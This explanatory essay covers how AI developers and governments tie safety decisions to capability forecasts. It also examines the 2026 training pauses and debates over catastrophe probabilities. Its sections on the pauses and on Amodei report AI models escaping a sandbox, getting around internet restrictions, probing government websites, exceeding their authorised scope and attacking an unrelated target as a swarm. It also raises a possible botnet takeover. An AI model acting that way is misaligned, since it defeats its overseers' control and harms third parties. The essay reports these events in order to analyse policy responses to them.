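Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out additional safeguards for models that reach specified thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability.

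The Critical rule is hard to follow without a forecast. If OpenAI has to protect a model while training it, it must start building the protection before tests can show that the model needs it. Google DeepMind addresses this problem more explicitly in its 2025 framework, which describes an alert threshold that a model should reach some time before it becomes dangerous.

To choose an alert threshold, a developer has to forecast how fast its models will improve. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by three points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs four months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, so the safeguards are ready seven months later. Scores rise by 21 points in that time, so the threshold should be no higher than 59. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, as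 METR estimated for Anthropic's models on some tasks, the threshold has to fall to about 40. If the developer kept the old threshold, its safeguards could be late even though it followed its own rules, although the timeline estimates in the EU's Code of Practice might reveal the problem.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives each correct word a probability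 of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity has an advantage over most tests because it tends to fall predictably as developers use more compute and data. A company could therefore estimate before training whether its next model would pass a threshold, and check the estimate afterwards. But lower perplexity does not show which dangerous tasks a model can do. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

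### What prompted the pauses of 2026

AI developers sometimes slowed down in 2026 despite racing each other. Their reasons show which kinds of information they considered worth a delay.

| Decision | Main prompt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training for about two weeks (August) | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Test |
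| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks (November) | Wish for better safeguards, with no incident |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period (November) | Forecast |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The company says its September pause allowed it to do safety and security work but put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Press Trust of India linked that pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Both accounts describe something that had already gone wrong.

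Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Capability tests are supposed to work this way, because OpenAI got the result while it could still withhold the model.

Anthropic will use an assessment of its safeguards, rather than a forecast, to decide when to start pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In November, it postponed the start from that month to January at the earliest, and it will extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory then. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company moved staff to security and fixed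 more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic's waiting period is the clearest case of a developer acting on a forecast about AI capabilities. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted this restriction because Amodei is worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but might be able to in the near future.

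The restriction is small. Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much each measure would delay dangerous capabilities:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
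|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. All these figures are medians of very uncertain estimates, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But a policymaker can use them to estimate how much a particular decision might change when dangerous capabilities arrive, which an ordinary AI timeline does not show.

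Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that models will go through six more generations once they start improving themselves, which he considers optimistic, so the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland estimates an even shorter delay, probably because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

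### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei had first called for slower development two months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of models. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task.

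His AI timeline alone cannot explain why he decided that the industry should slow down, because it was short both before and after that decision. He had already predicted very powerful AI for 2026 or 2027, and in February he still expected it within a few years while buying about as much compute as Anthropic's largest competitors. The new information was a measured acceleration and an incident.

The incident would have seemed much less important without a forecast. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he was worried about a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned. Given the trend in AI capabilities, he thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

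Amodei also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. A forecast can change a decision only if there is something useful to do in response, and he thought there wasn't in 2023.

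The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws can take time to pass while AI is advancing very quickly. Partly for this reason, he wants companies to set common standards voluntarily, without waiting for legislation.

Sceptics had reason to doubt that the essay would change Anthropic's conduct. One of the readings Alberto lists in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* is that the essay was marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. In September, Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would leave the rest of the slowdown to the industry as a whole.

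The November measures are evidence against the most cynical reading, because Anthropic adopted them alone and after its shares had begun trading. They may still have cost Anthropic fairly little, because a company that cannot serve all its customers can use the compute freed by delaying a training run to serve more of them. This is probably a case of instrumental use, but the forecast covered only the next year and led to modest changes.

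Competition helps explain why developers' responses to forecasts were modest. If Anthropic slows down alone, rivals can use the time to overtake it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit for all frontier developers. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Under shared rules, a developer that acted on a forecast would lose less ground to its rivals.

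### Forecasts that are also targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date could be the company's honest estimate of when the technology will be ready. It also gives staff a target and investors a reason to fund the work. Announcing the date may make OpenAI more likely to meet it, because the company can move people and compute to the project.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years. The semiconductor industry later published roadmaps based on continued progress, which showed suppliers what chipmakers would need and when.

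Suppose a company can spend 10 on a machine for making the next generation of chips, and will earn 25 if chipmakers are ready to use it. The investment is worthwhile if the chance that they will be ready is above 40 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 30 per cent will not build the machine, but a trusted roadmap might raise its estimate to 70 per cent and lead it to build. Chipmakers can then plan on having the machine, and the roadmap becomes more accurate because people believed it. Belief alone could not have kept the trend going, because engineers still had to solve the physical problems.

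Forecasts of AI demand can help make themselves come true. Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, about four times its annualised pace in mid-2026, and this helped support the valuation of more than $2 trillion it was seeking. Investors who believe such a forecast fund the data centres that Anthropic needs to serve enough customers to earn that revenue. If investors stop believing it, the forecast may prove wrong even if the technology improves as expected.

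Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less useful for coordinating companies than Moore's law was. Chipmakers could count the components on a chip, so everyone could see whether the industry was on schedule. AI developers do not agree on what AGI is, and a supplier cannot tell from an arrival date alone what to deliver next year. Amodei's estimate of how many gigawatts the industry will add each year is more like Moore's law, because power companies and chipmakers can plan around it.

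### Telling the roles apart

How a company's date changes with new evidence can help outsiders tell whether it is a forecast or a target. A forecast should move earlier when progress is faster than expected and later when it is slower, whereas a company may keep a target fixed and put more people on the project. If OpenAI keeps March 2028 through several large surprises in both directions, outsiders should treat it mainly as a target. They could also ask the company how likely it is to meet the date. A manager may reasonably set a target with a 30 per cent chance of success, but a government that reads it as the most likely date will prepare for the wrong year.

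A company's contracts are better evidence of what it believes than its interviews, because it loses money on a contract if its forecast is wrong. But the contracts also depend on how much the company would lose by buying too much or too little compute. Anthropic's refusal to order $1 trillion of compute a year therefore did not show that Amodei privately expected slow progress, nor do its enormous commitments show that it is certain of AGI.

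It also helps to ask who benefits if people believe a statement. In its prospectus, Anthropic cited a forecast that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said this was probably too low. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe such a claim. Anthropic's warning about shrinking margins could discourage investors, so it deserves somewhat more weight, although companies routinely list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

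Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But developers have the best information about one of the most important indicators, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues think individual companies may be reluctant to share this information because it could help competitors or attract regulation. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data partly solves this problem, since it lets an organisation that does not sell Anthropic's models estimate how fast those models are improving.

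## Whether and how to tie AI decisions to forecasts

Better measurements can show how fast AI is improving, but not how much officials should rely on forecasts of its future progress. Some researchers think estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are so poorly supported that governments should ignore them. Others think governments that wait for firmer evidence will prepare too late. People on both sides still support some of the same policies, including more government capacity to test AI models, so part of the dispute is about which decisions need a forecast at all.

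### The case against catastrophe probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the premise that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open models, which anyone can download and modify, owes an explanation to the people and companies that would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability can't serve as that explanation unless a sound method produced it.

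Their next premise is that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right.

| Kind of estimate | Basis | Where it works | Why they think it fails for AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | How often similar events have happened | Car insurance | Nothing similar has happened |
| Deductive | A reliable model of what causes the event | Asteroid impacts, combined with past observations | No reliable model covers technological progress and governance |
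| Subjective | The forecaster's judgement | Geopolitics, where forecasters have track records | Estimates differ enormously and nobody can check them |

Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to calculate the chance that people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

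They support their claim about subjective estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds.

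A good track record on other questions would not show whom to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious colleague also knows it but never gives a number below 1 per cent. They answer different questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the colleague is worse using the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

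Fewer forecasts are needed if both forecasters answer the same questions, because much of the luck then cancels out. About 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, including roughly 1,000 for events with a probability below 1 per cent. But nobody has even 1,000 resolved forecasts about rare disasters, so the argument still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that scoring rules inflate estimates is weaker. The logarithmic score heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. Yet they accept in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, the mean is about 2.8 per cent. An official using the cost-loss rule should use that number, even though it looks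 high, because the expected loss depends on the mean.

Their worry about who makes the forecasts is more serious. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting, and averaging their answers does not remove a bias they share.

### Where the critics disagree with them

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are clearer than words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves, and that numbers make contradictions easier to find.

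One of Hickman's own examples contains such a contradiction. She imagines a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, the person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The example supports Hickman's argument for using numbers, but also Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that most people handle very small probabilities badly.

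Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader's comment under the original essay raises a more basic objection, asking how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They answer objections of this kind by saying that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who believes that AI developers are already endangering everyone else would put the burden on the developers.

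Another reader points out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, they can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect one. AI has no such clear baseline, because developers work on making their models controllable just to sell a better product. Officials can therefore learn little from a single probability of catastrophe about what any one law would achieve.

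The 2022 tournament's two medians, 0.38 and 3 per cent, lead to different decisions only for precautions whose threshold lies between them. Both medians justify a cheap precaution with a lower threshold, so the disagreement is a bigger problem for expensive or restrictive policies, which are also the policies Narayanan and Kapoor most want governments to justify.

They still think forecasters can usefully predict AI's test scores and economic effects, because these events happen often enough to show who predicts them well. On AGI timelines, they share Michael Story's worry that a question precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were a poor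 guide to whether AI would replace workers.

### Policies that do not need a date

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can classify some risks as speculative and give them low priority. The asteroid example partly supports this objection, because a 2 per cent chance was a good reason to keep measuring.

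Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from harms nobody can predict in detail. They list measures that should help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to fund research that would reduce uncertainty about how AI will develop.

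But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that help only if AI develops like earlier technologies. Wide access to open models would help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think governments should cautiously support open models for now and be ready to change course. This advice makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, so it depends on a judgement about probability, although they give no number.

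By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had set out more clearly which policies need the strongest justification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. They are more doubtful about limiting who can have powerful AI, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

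If they are right about that gap, a test before release gives at most a few months' warning before a dangerous capability is widely available. That may be enough time for a software company to fix its products, but hardly enough to improve security at every hospital and school. The essay says governments have invested too little in such work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Resilience policies can take years to put in place, so governments that prefer them may have more use for a rough long-range forecast than governments that rely on emergency restrictions.

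The people most associated with short timelines agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on a good deal. In November 2025 the two published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Those three had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. They and Narayanan and Kapoor all wanted governments to build the expertise to track and evaluate AI, and independent auditors to test models during and after training. Someone who expects such AI in 2030 and someone who doesn't expect it for decades can therefore both support a government testing body, though they may disagree about its size and how quickly to build it.

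### Whether it costs more to prepare too late

The usual case for acting on short timelines is that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments that prepared in the 2020s will still have useful testing facilities and trained staff. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and then the case against giving short timelines too much weight.

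The money and staff have other uses, and badly designed rules can do lasting damage. Complicated regulations may reduce competition because large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can. Restrictions may also prevent people from using AI to defend computer networks. Some of these losses are hard to notice because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

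Officials can limit the argument by asking what each additional precaution would achieve. In the earlier example, a testing team that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 200 is worth building if the chance of the dangerous capability arriving is above 10 per cent. Suppose a second team at the same cost would prevent a further loss of only 60, and a third a further 25. The second team is worth building only if the chance is above 33 per cent (20/60), and the third only if it is above 80 per cent (20/25). An official who puts the chance at 20 per cent should fund only the first team, however bad the catastrophe would be, because the others would prevent too little of the loss.

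Sarma and colleagues do not choose between early and late timelines. They recommend matching each kind of policy to the evidence it needs:

| Policy | When to act | Role of the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing, monitoring and international forums | Now | Useful under any timeline |
| Security and safety measures | When tests demonstrate a capability | Assume the shorter plausible timelines |
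| Support for research and infrastructure | Continuously | Do not stop and start as forecasts change |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built beforehand | Gradual help assumes that disruption takes years |

*Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, similarly favours policies that keep options open, since laws often adapt too slowly to new technology.

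This approach is better for deciding what to start than how much to do. For example, training ten evaluators and training a hundred both count as building expertise. Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting still helps officials decide what to watch and when to reconsider policies that depend on a particular timeline. They accept that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time, so they want governments to begin immediately with measures that can be carried out quickly.

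### Why good forecasts may still have little effect

In *Powerless Predictions*, published a month after *AI 2027*, Leicht argues that forecasters have been right about much of AI's direction but have hardly influenced policy. He blames a gap between the people who make forecasts and the organisations that campaign for particular laws. He says almost nobody works out what a forecast implies for political strategy.

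Leicht points to several failures by people who campaigned for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. They did not anticipate that AI's growing commercial value would make governments less interested in safety. They also became closely associated with political parties, and an AI executive order signed by President Biden was later repealed. Some supported rules that used computing power to identify dangerous models, though that measure was becoming less precise. Leicht thinks this loss of precision contributed to the veto of a Californian safety bill.

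Most of these were failures to predict politics, so a better forecast of AI capabilities might not have prevented them. Leicht also chose his examples after he knew the outcomes. His argument about timing is stronger. He thinks politicians make major changes to AI policy only during short periods, such as after the first serious misuse or the first widely noticed job losses. An organisation that starts drafting a proposal when such a period begins will probably finish too late.

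He therefore wants each campaigning organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first should build alliances with unions and prepare labour policies, even though it may become almost irrelevant if a cyberattack comes first. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of political opportunity. An organisation that prepares a little for all of them has a 10 per cent chance of influencing policy, while one that specialises has a 50 per cent chance if its own kind arises and none otherwise. If four organisations each prepare for all four kinds and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 per cent. That chance rises to 50 per cent if each specialises in a different kind, but falls to about 23 per cent if they all specialise in the same one.

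A government cannot easily copy this strategy, because it remains responsible for the problems it chose not to prepare for. It could still assign different scenarios to different offices. That would fit Sarma and colleagues' advice to treat forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has come to think forecasts matter more than he once did. He used to tell people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many sensible policies hardly depended on the exact timeline. He now thinks most policymakers will not act unless they see the situation as urgent, so somebody has to make a credible case for urgency. He cites Covid-19, which arrived after many warnings about poor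 preparation for pandemics.

A policy that makes sense under every timeline may still win support only if people think the timeline is short, for the reason Brundage gives. But a credible early date may not be enough to create urgency. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, earlier dates did not make Americans more supportive of policies to deal with job losses, and officials in 2026 responded most visibly to incidents and existing models. Campaigners who need urgency also have a reason to choose the earliest plausible date, and they will lose credibility if it passes uneventfully. Leicht thinks safety advocates have already lost credibility by exaggerating near-term harms.

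### Agreeing on the action before the forecast arrives

If officials act only when they feel urgency, one solution is to make the decision in advance. Before Bangladesh's 2020 monsoon season, for example, the United Nations and its humanitarian partners agreed on what they would do if a severe flood threatened the area along the Jamuna River. They would start preparing when a forecast warned of such a flood up to ten days ahead, and release money if a second forecast, about five days ahead, showed the river rising well above the official danger level.

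Both conditions were met in July, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of this to send about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households shortly before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reports that households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agencies did not choose the households at random, so other factors may explain some of the difference. The study also compared these households with ones that received nothing, so it is better evidence for giving people cash than for giving it before a flood rather than after.

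Agencies could choose sensible thresholds because the river floods often and scientists have records of past floods. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since poor households benefit from $53 even if the water stays low. An agency planning for AGI has no record of past arrivals to help it set a threshold, but it can look for actions that would be useful even if the alarm proved false.

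### Requiring planners to use a long-range forecast

American electricity planners have to use long-range forecasts even if they find them unconvincing. In 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the companies that operate transmission grids to plan at least 20 years ahead, consider at least three scenarios, and repeat the exercise at least every five years. The order does not force them to build any particular line, so like the EU's rules for AI developers, it requires forecasts without ensuring that they change any decisions.

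Forecasts for the next few years affect spending more directly. PJM, which manages the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington DC, uses expected peak demand to decide how much generating capacity to buy in advance. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of its July 2024 capacity auction. Part of that cost, which customers pay, comes from expected data centres that companies may never build.

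Such forecasts can be much too high because a developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for the same power. In Ohio, developers had asked the utility AEP for more than 30 gigawatts for data centres. After state regulators made new data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, even if they did not use it, the requests fell to about 13 gigawatts. Some developers may have left because of the higher cost, but the size of the fall suggests many requests were never firm plans.

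These forecasts predict electricity demand, not what AI will be able to do. A more efficient chip can reduce the power a model needs even as the model improves. If models stopped improving but many more people used them, demand would still rise. A government that used electricity demand to predict when AGI will arrive could therefore be badly wrong.

A testing body could borrow from the Ohio rule and ask AI developers to book and pay for tests a year ahead, refunding only part of the fee if a model is late. Developers would then have a reason to give honest dates, and the body would know how many evaluators it needed. But a company that already wanted to avoid testing would have another reason not to book.

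### Using indicators to start a review

Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans. Examples include an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They recommend following several such indicators, including economic effects and the cost of training models, because each can mislead on its own.

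They do not want these thresholds to trigger policies automatically. It is hard to specify a dangerous capability years ahead, experts will disagree about its importance when it arrives, and the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the top on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

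That history can support either a review or an automatic rule. Passing an exam may not have required a new policy, in which case an automatic rule would have caused a serious mistake. But if officials tend to ignore important milestones, a review that asks the same officials to reconsider may achieve very little. Sarma and colleagues do not describe what governments should have done after each milestone, so it is hard to tell which explanation is better.

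Reviews also take time, and if models' task time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 68 per cent during a three-month review. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that when uncertainty is high, public bodies use rules that automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions if they see certain capabilities or patterns of misuse. Officials would revise the rules on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. Nobody has tested this framework, and a badly chosen threshold could suspend a useful public service.

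The choice between an automatic response and a review should probably depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Hiring evaluators too early wastes some money, but a government can give them other work. Banning a model too early may harm people who had nothing to do with the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor demand the strongest justification for this kind of policy. A government could therefore automate the hiring and require a review before the ban.

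### A trigger for funding a testing body

Suppose a national AI office has ten evaluators. The experts on its advisory board consider that number reasonable, whether they expect short or long AI timelines. Officials believe the team will be too small once AI models can complete week-long projects, because each test will take longer and cover more ways a model could cause harm. They plan to hire 20 more people, which will take a year, including security checks.

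The office could use the longest task time horizon of any tested model at an 80 per cent success rate, measured every three months. As with a developer's alert threshold, it must allow for the gap between measurements as well as the hiring time, which together come to 15 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 13-fold (2^(15/4)) in that time. The office would then have to start hiring when the horizon reaches about three hours to have the team ready before it reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the office can wait until it reaches about nine hours.

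A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours in May 2026, by METR's measurements. An office that adopted the cautious threshold after that date should start hiring immediately. The same may be true of many long-range plans, because officials who work backwards from the preparation time can find that they should already have started.

The full arrangement might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Rule | How it could fail |
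|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | Fund ten evaluators under any timeline | A later government cuts the budget |
| Indicator | Longest 80 per cent task time horizon, measured quarterly on unpublished tasks | The most capable model is inside a company that does not allow testing |
| Threshold | Three hours | Progress is faster than the four-month doubling time |
| Responsible office | The head of the AI office confirms the result within ten working days | The head delays because the result is politically awkward |
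| Preparation time | 12 months | Qualified people do not want to work for government salaries |
| Agreed action | The finance ministry releases money for 20 evaluators from a reserve, unless a minister publishes reasons for refusing within 30 days | The ministry has already spent the reserve |

The doubling time is probably the weakest part of the calculation. If models' horizon doubled every four months from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, it would reach 40 hours around the end of July 2027. An office that started hiring in May 2026 would have its team ready two months earlier. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, models would reach 40 hours around the beginning of January 2027, and the team would be more than four months late. The office could guard against this by recalculating the threshold after every measurement.

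Officials may want a second measurement before they spend the money, since one result can be misleading. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that some people changed their view of AI's future because GPT-5 disappointed them. But waiting three more months for a second measurement raises the worst-case delay to 18 months, so the threshold would have to fall to about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Hiring is easy to reverse, so acting on the first result may be better.

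The indicator could also stop rising while models continue to improve, if testers cannot produce enough long tasks. To measure a 40-hour horizon, they need many tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and they have to pay people to complete them for comparison. METR's measure also mainly covers software, so a model could become dangerous in biology without passing the threshold. The office would need separate tests for that risk, with evaluators who understand biology.

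Developers' reports could fill some of the gaps, especially on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to adopt their own models much faster than cautious institutions such as hospitals do. An indicator based on how quickly the wider economy adopts AI could therefore miss rapid progress inside those companies. But companies can define the automation of research in many ways, so a threshold such as Sarma and colleagues' 50 per cent would need a common definition and outside checks before governments could use it to decide when to release public money.

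The plan gives the office more evaluators but has no procedure for what happens if they find a dangerous model. The office could agree to start a review within a few days of a serious test result and present ministers with options it has already drafted. Ministers would still decide whether to restrict the model, and would have to explain their decision to the people it affects. The office should also set a condition for scaling back. For example, if the longest horizon has not doubled after 18 months of reliable measurements, the office could stop filling vacant posts until progress speeds up again.
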